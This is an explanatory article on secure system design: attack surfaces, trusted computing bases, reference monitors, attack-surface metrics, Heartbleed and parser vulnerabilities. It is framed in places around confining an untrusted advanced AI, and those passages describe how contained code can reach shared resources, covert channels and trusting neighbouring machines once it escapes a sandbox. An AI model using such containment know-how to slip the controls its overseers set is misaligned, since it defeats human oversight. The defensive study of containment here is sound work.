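# Attack surface and external dependencies in secure system design, and in containing advanced AI

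## What are attack surfaces, dependencies and trusted components?

The attack surface of a computer system is the parts that an attacker can reach and use: the functions that take in or give out data, the channels that carry the data, and any stored data that the system shares. A dependency is any outside component, service, supplier or person that the system needs in order to work correctly. Engineers began to study both seriously in the 1960s and 1970s, when time-sharing machines first let people who had no reason to trust one another run programs on the same computer. Much of the vocabulary dates from then, and people who want to contain an advanced AI now use it too. In their case, the program that worries them is already running inside the system.

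### A picture server

A photography club, for example, might keep its members' pictures on one server. Members log in and upload files. The server uses a code library, a package of ready-made code that someone outside the club wrote, to decode each picture and produce a thumbnail. Every night the server fetches library updates from the supplier. An administrator opens and closes accounts and installs software.

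The club also has rules about who may do what, which engineers call a security policy. Members may read and change only their own pictures, strangers may see none of them, and only the administrator may change the software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make the system break these rules. If a specially built picture file can make the decoder run commands hidden in the file, the decoder has a vulnerability. If the decoder turns every sky green, it has a bug but not a vulnerability. Bernstein (2007) argues in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, a retrospective on the mail program he wrote, that every security hole is a bug because it violates something the user requires.

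The obvious places to attack this server are the upload form and the login page. An attacker could also use the update channel, since anyone who controls the supplier's machine can send data through it, or the stored pictures, if the server ever opens one member's file on behalf of another. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, the definition of *attack surface* covers points on the boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. This includes outputs, such as an error message that reveals which account names exist. Researchers have proposed formal ways to measure attack surfaces, but a plain list is enough to start with.

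The dependencies are a different list: the image library, its supplier, the operating system, the processor, the electricity company and the administrator. The club has never heard of some of them. If the image library calls a decompression library by another author, that second library is a transitive dependency, which means the server relies on it only because one of the server's own dependencies does.

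A third list, called the trusted computing base, contains all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy. It includes the processor, the operating system, the code that checks who owns each picture, and the update program, which can replace other software on the machine. The administrator could also quickly break the policy, but she isn't part of the trusted computing base because the definition covers only hardware and software.

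In security, a part is trusted if its failure would break the policy, however good or bad the part is. The word often misleads people at first because in ordinary speech it is a compliment. An administrator who copies the members' pictures and sells them was trusted all along, which is why she could do it. Bernstein defines untrusted code just as strictly, as code that cannot violate the user's security requirements no matter what it does or how many bugs it has. A designer therefore wants as much code as possible to be untrusted.

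The table below adds a few minor parts to the server to show how the lists differ. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program inside it can reach or change.

| Part | Can an attacker reach it over the network? | Is it a dependency? | Can its failure break the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public guestbook, written by the club, in its own sandbox | Yes | No | No |
| Image library inside the main server program | Yes, through uploaded files | Yes | Yes |
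| Image library in a sandbox that sees one picture at a time | Yes, through uploaded files | Yes | No, while the sandbox holds |
| Update program and its supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The club's own start-up script that sets folder permissions | No | No | Yes |
| Administrator | Yes, by email | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity supply | No | Yes | No |

The image library appears twice, with the same code and the same exposure but different surroundings. Bernstein shows why surroundings matter with a real flaw. In 2003 Mark Dowd found a hole in Sendmail, then a very widely used mail program, in the code that extracts an email address from a message header. An attacker could take over the whole machine by sending it a message. Bernstein imagines running the same code under an interpreter that lets it read only that message and affect the rest of the system only by printing one string. An attacker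 who took complete control of the code could then choose which address it printed, but they could already do that by writing a different address in the message. The code is as exposed as before but is no longer trusted. As Bernstein admits, the argument requires a policy that lets senders control that address. It also depends on the interpreter enforcing its limits correctly.

### Threat models

The electricity supply's "no" in the last column depends on what the club wants to protect, and from whom. A threat model states who might attack, what they can reach and do, and what must be protected. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder sorted violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use. Denial of use includes crashing the system or firing a bullet into the computer. The club's policy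 so far covers only reading and changing. If the club also promises that members can always get at their pictures, a power cut breaks the policy and the table needs a new entry.

The attackers vary as much as the harms. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* counts thieves, blackmailers, people who break in for fun and testers hired by the owner as adversaries. A networked machine has to withstand attacks by any of them from anywhere in the world. Saltzer and Schroeder considered the biggest complication to be that the intruder may be a legitimate user. In the club's case, this would be a member with a valid password who wants access to somebody else's pictures.

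Whether a defence is adequate can depend on the attacker's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough if the attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords per second gets through all of them in under half a second. Few defences allow such a calculation, because the attacker can look for a programming error instead of guessing, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take.

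This is an example of a general difficulty that the paper calls a negative requirement. The club wants to prevent *all* unauthorized use, and to prove that it had succeeded, it would have to show that it had anticipated every possible threat. A threat model makes the job finite, but the club may have no defense against threats the model leaves out.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, with some of them writing their own programs on it. No machine on the market could keep such users apart safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, proposed building systems around a *reference monitor*. This mechanism enforces the security policy by checking every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that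 program's user may do.

The panel drew the permissions as a table, with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (a file, a device, a program). In the club's version, the cell where Ana's row meets the column for Ben's pictures is empty. When a program running for Ana asks for one of Ben's files, the mechanism looks up the cell and refuses. Anderson set three requirements for any hardware and software that does this job:

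- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, the checks are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and then has to be tamper-proof and fully analysed as well.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works correctly in every case.

The demand for smallness follows from the limits of testing. The Air Force already had "tiger teams", people who tried to break into systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. Only a complete analysis could give grounds for confidence, and people can't completely analyse an enormous system.

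The Honeywell HIS 635 computer had a plausible design but met none of the requirements for a reference monitor. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the mechanism would make the mechanism 200,000–300,000 instructions long, far too many to analyse. Anderson thought the number of successful break-ins was enough to show that the system was not tamperproof. He made a similar criticism of every other commercial system then on sale.

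In a system built to this plan, the trusted computing base can be little more than the mechanism and the hardware it runs on, whereas in a system like GCOS III it includes nearly the whole system.

The reference monitor also depends on correctly identified users, physical protection for the machine, protected communication lines and working hardware. If someone steals the club administrator's password, the mechanism will check and approve every request the thief makes.

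Anderson also identified a problem with dependencies. Nearly all buyers left maintenance and improvements to the manufacturer, so they couldn't guarantee that nobody had planted a trap door, a hidden route around the checks. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, raised the same doubt, so somebody had to either certify it or check its output independently. The panel wanted security-cleared staff to write the critical modules in a secure environment. Most companies can't do that, and neither can a photography club that downloads its updates every night.

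### Five design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that no one knew how to build a system without flaws. They instead offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Five of them apply directly to attack surfaces and dependencies.

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This is sensible advice for any machine, but "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" stresses it for protection code because flaws there can go unnoticed in normal use. Members would see wrong thumbnail colours on the first day, but a flaw that lets Ana open Ben's pictures through an odd sequence of requests may never show up, because ordinary members don't send such requests. Somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is only practical if there isn't much code.

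*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Under this default, people are more likely to notice and fix an omission from the rules. If the club lists the people who may see a shared album and forgets Ben, he complains and the administrator fixes the list. If the club instead lists the people who may *not* see the album and forgets Ben, he can see it and nobody complains, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

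Under *complete mediation*, the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. This is close to Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. In practice, designers have a reason to skip some checks, because a system runs faster if it reuses earlier results. Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 list, gives the common example of a user's permission to a file changing after the operating system has checked it and opened the file. If an administrator revokes Ben's permission at noon and the system relies on the earlier check, his program could still be reading the file at midnight.

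*Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the access their task needs. The image library has to read one picture and write one thumbnail, so it doesn't need the network or the list of accounts. Restricting its access limits the damage from an error, and if somebody misuses the network later, the administrator has fewer programs to investigate.

Bernstein calls the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". In his example, researchers confined a Netscape browser helper program that looked up internet addresses, so that it could not touch the local disk. A bug in the helper still allowed an attacker to seize control of it, falsify every later lookup and steal the user's web connections. Bernstein is right that the bug needed fixing even after the confinement. But Saltzer and Schroeder mainly claimed that least privilege limits damage, and keeping an attacker away from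 the disk does limit damage. The example instead refutes the belief that a program with few privileges is therefore untrusted.

The helper was a problem because it handled data from many sources in one place. The remaining principle, *least common mechanism*, addresses this by minimising the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for it. Anything shared is a possible path for information between users, and it has to satisfy every user, which is harder than satisfying a few. They recommended supplying a new function as a library that each user runs separately, where possible, rather than adding it to the operating system's core, which everyone shares. Smith compares this kind of leak to interference between two badly shielded audio cables in one bundle, where a loud signal on one becomes audible on the other. Programs that share a processor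 or memory can leak in a similar way through a covert channel, a path that the designers never intended for communication.

On the club's server, this principle determines whether the sandbox in the table works. Suppose a single decoder process handles everybody's pictures, inside a sandbox with no network and no account list. Ana uploads a malicious file that takes over the decoder, which then copies the next picture in the queue, Ben's, into a thumbnail for Ana. Least privilege alone does not prevent this. Using a fresh decoder for each picture would, provided that it starts clean and can read only that picture. Bernstein expects most programmers to reject such an arrangement as too slow without trying it.

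Saltzer and Schroeder considered these principles guides rather than laws, and took a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to look again. By Smith's account, practitioners have kept some of the principles and dropped others. He found least privilege and fail-safe defaults in wide use in 2012. Least common mechanism was too, though more because computers had become cheap than because people were following the advice. Economy of mechanism had been "left far behind", since vendors sell new features and each one adds complexity. Complete mediation had suffered as companies spread their checks over firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, each of which has only partial information. He also thought the field had ignored or abandoned psychological acceptability, the principle that protection should be easy for people to use correctly. This is one expert's reading of textbooks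 and practice, and he did not measure any systems. Still, the principles he found in decline include economy of mechanism and complete mediation, the two closest to what Anderson demanded of a reference monitor.

### Keeping outsiders out and keeping programs in

Before the Air Force study, computer security mostly meant a barrier, which Anderson describes as surrounding both the machine and its users. Everyone inside was cleared for the most secret item on the system, so the threat came from outside, and guards, procedures and protected lines dealt with it. A malicious user with legitimate access is already inside the barrier, so the part of the system that runs the user's programs has to control what each program can refer to.

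The untrustworthy party can be a program rather than a person. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word *confinement* for letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The image library is a borrowed program in this sense. Even if its author is honest, a malicious picture or a bad update can let an attacker control the decoder. An AI that its operators do not fully trust poses the same problem, since it has to work on real data from inside the system.

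Most defences on the club's server either keep strangers out or keep programs contained, but not both. The login page and the check that rejects forged updates keep strangers out. The sandbox around the decoder and the rule that blocks outgoing connections contain programs. The operating system's access check does both, by stopping a stranger who has no account and a decoder that tries to open the wrong file. The update check relies on the supplier's digital signature, so if someone breaks into the supplier and signs a malicious update there, the update will pass, and only the defences that contain programs can then help.

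The attack surface depends on the attacker's position. A stranger on the internet can try the login page, the guestbook and perhaps a few other points. Code running inside the decoder can try every request that the operating system accepts from a program, every file or piece of memory it shares with other programs, and the timing of its own work, if another program can observe that. Two engineers can therefore produce almost entirely different lists of the same server's attack surface if one is thinking of the stranger and the other of code inside the decoder.

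A program that escapes containment on one machine can also break into other machines that trust it. Anderson noticed this kind of trust in the military networks of 1972, where computers generally accepted one another's messages as valid, on a basis he considered questionable. A malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise the entire network. If the club's server sends its backups to a second machine, a decoder that escapes its sandbox and takes over the server can log in to the second machine with the server's password.

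## How can an attack surface be measured?

A plain list shows the photography club where an attacker could start, but not whether next year's server will be safer than this year's. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) proposes counting the opportunities for attack in each version of a system and comparing the totals. The paper criticizes two measures that developers often use instead, the number of bugs they have found and the number of public security bulletins that mention the product. A bug count leaves out the bugs nobody has found yet, one of which an attacker may be about to use. A bulletin count treats every copy of the product alike, even if one office has a risky feature on and another has it off.

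### Counting opportunities in Windows

Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, listed 17 features of Windows that attackers were likely to use. They included open sockets (connection points where a program waits for network traffic), guest accounts, and files that anyone may change. Pincus and Wing added three more, for active content that the browser and mail program might run. Each feature has a weight. An open socket counts 1.0, while a named pipe, a channel that outsiders usually can't reach over the internet, counts 0.8. A service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if Windows starts it by default and 0.9 if it runs with an administrator's rights, so a service with both counts 2.1. The total is the *relative attack surface quotient*, or RASQ.

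Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, scored 598.3, and Windows 2000, which came with IIS already on, scored 342.2. When the researchers followed Microsoft's checklists for locking down the web server, the scores fell to 395.4 and 305.1. Windows Server 2003 scored lowest, and turning on IIS added little to its score.

These scores agreed with what users had seen. Code Red and Nimda, worms that spread from machine to machine by themselves, were far more dangerous to NT machines with IIS than to those without it, and Code Red didn't affect the locked-down configurations. Many people whose Windows 2000 machines were infected, including one of the three researchers, didn't know they were running a web server.

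Howard and colleagues nonetheless advise against relying on the total score, because it adds unlike things, such as sockets and accounts. A system with fifty open sockets and no badly protected folders could score about the same as one with no open sockets and fifty badly protected folders, though the two need quite different repairs. Comparing sockets with sockets and folders with folders is more informative. If a score is low because features are off, it will rise when the owner turns them on. Howard and colleagues also call it a big mistake to compare Windows with Linux in this way, because their features and threat models differ.

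The method also requires an expert like Howard. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) describe their attempt to repeat it on four versions of Linux. They picked 14 features from public vulnerability bulletins but found no systematic way to weight them, so they counted them all equally. Debian had a smaller attack surface than Red Hat, which fitted its reputation. But measuring a different kind of program would still have required an expert and a history of attacks on that program.

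### Entry points, exit points, channels and data

Manadhata and Wing therefore derive the list from the program itself. Most attackers have to send data into a system or get data out of it, so the two researchers define the three parts of an attack surface by how data moves in and out:

- *Entry points and exit points* are the methods (functions in the program's code) that receive data from outside or send data out.
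- *Channels* are the means of connecting to the system, such as sockets.
- *Untrusted data items* are stored things, such as files, cookies and database records, that the program reads or writes and that an attacker may be able to reach as well.

On the club's server, the function that accepts an upload is a direct entry point. It passes the bytes to the picture decoder, which makes the decoder an indirect entry point. The function that writes the log is an exit point, the web socket is a channel, and the stored pictures are untrusted data items.

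Some of these are more useful to an attacker than others, so each one gets a ratio of its damage potential to the effort of reaching it. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. A channel's depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type. For example, a file can carry executable code, while an entry in the Windows registry can't. The effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. A function that runs as root, the all-powerful account on a Unix machine, has a high ratio if anyone can call it without logging in and a low one if only an administrator can.

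The final step is to add up the ratios, separately for each kind of resource. If d is damage potential and e is effort, the measure of the attack surface is

⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) ⟩

where m stands for each method that is an entry or exit point, c for each channel, and i for each untrusted data item.

Suppose the club still runs an old file-transfer service as root for members who upload hundreds of pictures at once, while the main web program runs under an ordinary account. The club sets the damage value at 5 for root and 3 for the ordinary account. It sets the effort value at 1 for no login, 3 for a member's login and 5 for root access.

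| Methods | Damage | Effort | Number | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web program, open to anyone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Web program, members only | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| File-transfer service, open to anyone | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| File-transfer service, members only | 5 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The methods add up to 47. Each service has one socket that anyone can reach, and each socket counts as 1, for a total of 2. For data, every file has a damage value of 1. The web program uses six files that a member can change and five that only root can change, which makes 6/3 + 5/5 = 3. The file-transfer service has five root-only files and a log that anybody can write to, which makes 5/5 + 1/1 = 2. The data total is therefore 5, and the server's attack surface is ⟨47, 2, 5⟩.

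If the administrator switches off the file-transfer service, the measure falls to ⟨22, 1, 3⟩. The service accounted for only 9 of the 23 methods but more than half of the method total, because it ran as root. If the members object and she keeps the service, she can run it under the ordinary account instead, which reduces the method total to 37 and leaves the channel and data totals unchanged.

### Two FTP daemons and two mail servers

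In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) measured real programs that were much larger, at 26,000 to 34,000 lines of C each. Two were FTP daemons, background programs that transfer files, and two were IMAP servers, which let people read mail stored on another machine. The researchers counted a method as a direct entry or exit point if it called a standard C routine for input or output. To find each method's privilege and access rights, they marked where the code changes the program's privilege and where it checks the user's password. They then ran each program and watched which channels it opened and which files it used.

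| Program | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD 1.2.10 | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |
| Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus 2.2.10 | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Two of these totals don't match the published counts and weights, which give 322.0 for ProFTPD's methods and 473.67 for Courier's, but the rankings are the same either way.

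Most of Courier's method total comes from 56 entry and exit points that run as root and that anyone can use before logging in. Each has a ratio of 5, so together they contribute 280. Cyrus runs under a special account that can read everybody's mail but isn't root, and the researchers gave that account a damage value of 4. Cyrus does worse on channels because it opens an extra socket through which users edit their mail filters.

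The counts are also too low, as Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge. They had no tool to find indirect entry points automatically, so they counted only some of those in the mail servers and none in the FTP daemons. This gap is serious because, on the club's server, a measurement that stopped at the upload function would miss the picture decoder.

### Does a larger surface allow more attacks?

Manadhata and Wing prove that, in a particular sense, a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks. Suppose two similar systems, A and B, are in the same environment and face the same attacker. A has the larger attack surface if it has every entry and exit point, channel and untrusted data item that B has, and at least one more. If the systems are otherwise equal, then attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B), which means that every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A allows at least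 one that B does not. An attacker can do anything to A that they can do to B because A has all the same parts, and A's extra part allows at least one sequence of steps that is impossible in B.

A companion theorem covers two systems, A and B, that have the same parts but different privileges or access rights. If A's parts can do more damage or take less effort to reach than B's, A allows every potential attack that B does, and possibly more.

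A "potential attack" is any sequence of steps in which the system takes in or gives out data, including Ana uploading a picture of her dog. Having more potential attacks therefore doesn't mean that a system will suffer more break-ins. The theorem also applies only when one surface contains the other, as with the club's server before and after the switch-off. ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD each have parts that the other lacks, so ProFTPD's lower method total doesn't prove that it allows fewer attacks.

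The size of an attack surface also depends on the attacker. Closing the file-transfer socket gives a stranger on the internet fewer ways to attack, but it may not restrict code already inside the decoder or an AI in a sandbox.

### Code quality, weights and conflicting totals

Manadhata and Wing leave code quality out of their measure on purpose. A decoder full of memory errors gets the same damage-to-effort ratio as one that somebody has checked line by line, if both have the same privilege and access rights. In ordinary risk analysis, the risk from a set of events is the sum of each event's probability times its consequence. In their version, the consequence is the damage-to-effort ratio, and the probability is the chance that the method has a flaw an attacker can exploit. That chance is very hard to estimate, so they set it to 1 for every method, on the grounds that a method without a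 known flaw today may turn out to have one later. They regard improving the code and reducing the surface as separate jobs, and think a vendor should do both.

This is a sensible way to prepare for unknown flaws but a weaker basis for choosing between two products. Manadhata and colleagues describe ProFTPD as "more secure" than Wu-FTPD along the method dimension, but a buyer could conclude that only if the two teams wrote equally good code.

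Adding up ratios can also give a wrong answer, as Manadhata and Wing's own example shows. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, gets a higher total than a system with a single entry point whose ratio is 999, though the first is intuitively safer. They reply that people should only compare similar systems, where such extremes are unlikely. That works for two mail servers, but it's less reassuring for a designer deciding whether to split one powerful program into many weak ones, which is the kind of choice that least privilege calls for.

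The weights are judgements, and they can determine which system ranks higher. Manadhata and colleagues tested this by varying the gaps between the values assigned to successive levels of privilege and of access rights from 1 to 20. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD's method total is 349.7 and Wu-FTPD's is 444.6. With a privilege gap of 17 and an access gap of 6, the totals are 1,785.3 and 1,672.1, which reverses the ranking. The ranking of the mail servers hardly ever changed, because Courier has over 220 entry and exit points and Cyrus has 147.

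They advise choosing a medium gap for privilege and a medium or large one for access rights, so that both influence the outcome. But this doesn't establish how much worse it is to lose root than an ordinary account. If two programs are about the same size and their ranking depends on the gap, it is better to treat the comparison as a tie.

When the totals rank the programs differently, as they do for both pairs, Manadhata and colleagues tell the buyer to decide which risk matters most. Someone worried about an attacker gaining privileges on the machine should choose Cyrus, and someone worried about the number of open channels should choose Courier.

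Heumann, Keller and Türpe (2010), in *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, also measure the attack surface as a single number. They score a website on 22 components, such as file uploads, cookies and scripts from other sites, and treat the scores as a vector whose length is the overall result. The music site last.fm scored 35.74 on a scale from 0 to about 61. Cookies account for almost half of the squared length, because the researchers gave cookies from other sites a heavy weight. They describe their weights as estimates and want future versions to use tested ones. They also publish the full vector, without which a developer wouldn't know to look at the cookies.

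### Evidence that the measures work

Manadhata and colleagues first asked 20 experienced Linux administrators about their approach. Nineteen agreed that methods and channels were the right things to measure, and 17 agreed about data. Fourteen accepted the damage-to-effort ratio as a sign of how likely an attacker is to use a given method, channel or data item, and four rejected it. Only nine thought that a channel's protocol indicates how much damage it could do, and only nine thought so of a data item's type. Those who disagreed said that the damage depends on the method that processes the data, so the researchers suggested giving every channel and data item the same damage value. The survey shows that the approach makes sense to people who run such systems, but it doesn't establish that their judgments are correct.

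The researchers also examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006. Many covered several flaws or several versions of Windows, so there were 202 observations. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. The figure for methods was almost bound to be that high, because "method" here means the code that contains the flaw. Microsoft's severity ratings rose with a method's privilege and fell with the access rights an attacker needed. That relationship would be expected, because Microsoft bases its ratings on the impact of a flaw and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are very close to damage and effort.

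Two worms provide more direct evidence. Sasser exploited a flaw in an interface that anyone could call in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, and Sasser did not affect that version. The Zotob worm failed against Windows XP and Server 2003 for a similar reason. These cases show how a smaller attack surface can protect a system against a flaw that its makers don't know about. But both are hand-picked successes, and a fair test would include worms that succeeded despite a reduced attack surface.

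In 2007 Manadhata and colleagues had not yet compared specific results, such as the FTP totals, with real attacks. Manadhata and Wing later looked at patches for open-source programs, including Firefox and ProFTPD. They reasoned that a patch should lower a program's measurement because it makes the program safer, and they found that a majority of patches did. This is modest support, because under their definition a patch can fix a dangerous flaw without changing any privilege or access right.

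Researchers can use crash reports to test the underlying idea on a much larger scale. When a program crashes, the computer can record a *stack trace*, a list of the functions that were running. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig, Morrison and colleagues, 2015) used traces from users' crashes to estimate which code lies on the attack surface, a task that otherwise takes expertise and a lot of manual work. In a trial on Windows 8, the method selected 48.4% of the binaries (compiled program files), and these contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, a selected binary had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as an unselected one.

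This is good evidence that flaws cluster in some parts of a system and that crashes help to find them. It is weaker evidence about attack surfaces in Manadhata and Wing's sense, because a crash trace does not show the ratio of damage to effort. Researchers may also have looked harder for flaws in exposed code, which would make the rest appear to have fewer flaws than it does. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* acknowledges that its method is approximate, since code joins the list only after it has been involved in a crash. In *Advanced Metrics for Risk-Based Attack Surface Approximation*, Theisen and Williams studied nine million crashes each from Windows 8 and Windows 8.1. They found that the surface changed over time and that vulnerabilities were more likely near the system's edge.

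Measuring an attack surface helps a team decide which code to review first. Half of Windows is still an enormous amount of code, but a team that can't review everything is better off starting with the half that holds nearly all the known flaws. Theisen, Murphy and Williams (2017), in *Risk-based attack surface approximation*, recommend using crash data to decide where to start.

A scoring scheme from 2025 puts known flaws back into the measure. It produces a score between 0 and 1 by combining the damage-to-effort ratio, the findings of a tool that scans the program's code, and data from two public catalogues: CVE (known vulnerabilities) and CWE (common types of weakness). This partly addresses the complaint about code quality, but it also makes the score depend partly on which flaws people have already found and recorded, which Howard and colleagues were trying to avoid in 2003.

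## How does an external input become a vulnerability?

Manadhata and Wing's measure treats every entry point as if it were flawed, so it doesn't explain how a flaw turns an input into harm. An input usually goes through four steps. When Ana uploads a picture, the club's server receives the bytes, parses them, stores the result, and acts on it, for example by making a thumbnail. Parsing turns bytes into something structured, such as a picture with a width, a height and a colour for each pixel.

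*The Bugs We Have to Kill* (Bratus, Patterson and Shubina, 2015) points out that rechecking every assumption on every line is impractical, so the rest of the program relies on whatever the parser was supposed to establish. Suppose a picture is 70,000 pixels wide and the parser keeps the width in a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 65,535. The width wraps round to 4,464. If later code sets aside space for 4,464 columns and then writes 70,000, it overwrites whatever is stored next in memory.

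### Heartbleed

In April 2014 the OpenSSL project announced a flaw, known as Heartbleed, in its widely used library for encrypted connections. The encryption protocol, TLS, has an optional *heartbeat* message that lets one computer check that the other is still there. The sender includes some data, the payload, and states its length. The receiver sends the same payload back.

An attack went through the four steps like this:

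1. **Received.** The attacker sends a heartbeat with a payload of 5 bytes and a stated length of, say, 60,000.
2. **Parsed.** OpenSSL reads the stated length but doesn't compare it with the size of the message that arrived.
3. **Stored.** The 5 bytes sit in memory next to other data that the program is using.
4. **Acted on.** OpenSSL copies 60,000 bytes into its reply, starting from the payload. The last 59,995 are whatever happened to be there.

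NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* gives the missing check as 1 + 2 + payload + 16 ≤ the length of the message. The 1 is a byte for the message type, the 2 is for the field that states the payload's length, and the 16 is for padding. A heartbeat that correctly states its 5-byte payload is 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes long, so it passes. The attacker's message is also 24 bytes long but states a payload of 60,000 bytes, so the sum is 60,019 and the message fails.

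According to OpenSSL (2014), the flaw could reveal up to 64k of memory to a connected client or server. A malicious visitor could therefore read a website's memory, and a malicious website could read a visitor's. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), which reproduces the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, notes that people had used it to read private keys, and anyone with a site's private key can impersonate the site.

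Normal use didn't reveal the problem, because normal software sends the correct length. The flawed code had been in public releases for about two years when Neel Mehta of Google reported it, and every program that used those versions of the library had the same flaw. OpenSSL added the check in version 1.0.1g. The project told users who couldn't upgrade to recompile the library without heartbeats, which removed the entry point.

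A small change to an input is often enough to trigger such a flaw. *Systematically Detecting Packet Validation Vulnerabilities in Embedded Network Stacks* (2023) examined 61 vulnerabilities in the networking code of small devices. One or two changes to a single packet could trigger most of them, though the attacker might first have to bring the connection into the right state.

### Input formats as languages

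Fixing Heartbleed took one extra comparison, but for some formats no complete check exists. This is a central claim of language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) set out in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. They treat an input format as a language, meaning the set of all valid messages. The code that reads the input is a *recogniser*, which should accept every message in the language and reject everything else. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by how powerful a recogniser they need.

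| Class of language | What the recogniser needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | A date such as 2026-10-07 |
| Context-free | A stack as well, to keep track of nesting | Albums inside albums, to any depth |
| Context-sensitive | Working memory that grows with the message | A field of any length, with its length stated earlier |
| Recursively enumerable | A general-purpose computer with unlimited memory | A file that contains a program and is valid only if the program finishes |

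For some kinds of input, no recogniser can give the right answer for every file. Suppose club members can upload slideshows that contain small programs, and the club wants a checker that says whether each program will eventually finish. If a perfect checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "never finishes". Either answer would be wrong, so no perfect checker can exist. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and problems that no program can solve for every input are called *undecidable*. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

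Sassaman and colleagues think some formats keep producing vulnerabilities, however much people test them, because the formats' designers unwittingly gave programmers an undecidable problem. Their examples include PDF, which can contain JavaScript, and the combination of HTML5 and CSS3. For SQL, the database query language, they recommend defining the small subset that an application needs and accepting nothing else.

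But undecidability only rules out a checker that is always right. The club could reject any slideshow it can't prove harmless, which would also exclude some good ones, or stop every slideshow after ten seconds. Sassaman and colleagues say that no "80/20" approximation is possible for such problems, but that claim is too strong. Browsers run scripts from strangers without first predicting their behavior, and rely on limiting what the scripts can do.

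Undecidability doesn't explain Heartbleed either, because a heartbeat message has a maximum size, so the set of valid messages is finite and easy to check. LangSec is more useful for identifying where programmers are likely to make mistakes. Bratus and colleagues report that experienced attackers prefer variable-length fields to fixed ones, especially when several stated lengths have to agree, because the parser then has more to keep track of.

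Two parsers can also be dangerous together if they read the same message differently. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues describe a case involving certificates, the signed files that tell a browser which site it has reached. Researchers put several names in one certificate: an attacker's site, two banks, and a wildcard that matches anything. OpenSSL returned only the attacker's site, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site. An issuer that read only the first name could have signed it without noticing the others. For all but the simpler classes of language, no algorithm can always determine whether two grammars describe the same language.

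The LangSec advice is to choose the simplest format that does the job and to generate the recogniser from a written grammar instead of coding it by hand. *The Postel Principle Patch* recommends formats that are regular or at most context-free, with no length fields. The program should also validate the whole message before acting on any of it. In *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs*, Bratus and Patterson (2012) call code that mixes validation with processing a "shotgun parser". If the club's server creates an album and adds three pictures before finding that the fourth is malformed, it has already changed its records based on a bad message.

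The evidence for this advice consists of theory and case studies, and doesn't include a measured comparison of programs that follow it with programs that don't. Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a correct parser can still be exploited. For example, a valid request to delete Ben's pictures does harm if Ana sends it and the server carries it out.

### Weird machines

An input that gets past the checks may at first only put the program into a state its programmer never planned for. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) explains what an attacker can do from there. The programmer means to build a machine with a set of allowed states and rules for moving between them. The real program simulates that machine on a computer whose memory can be in vastly more states. A *weird state* is one that has no counterpart in the intended machine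 and isn't a normal step between two states that have one.

The program usually keeps running in a weird state. It applies its ordinary operations to each new input, but those operations now have effects that nobody designed. Dullien calls the result a *weird machine*. The attacker's inputs are the machine's instructions, and an *exploit* is a program for it that breaks the security policy.

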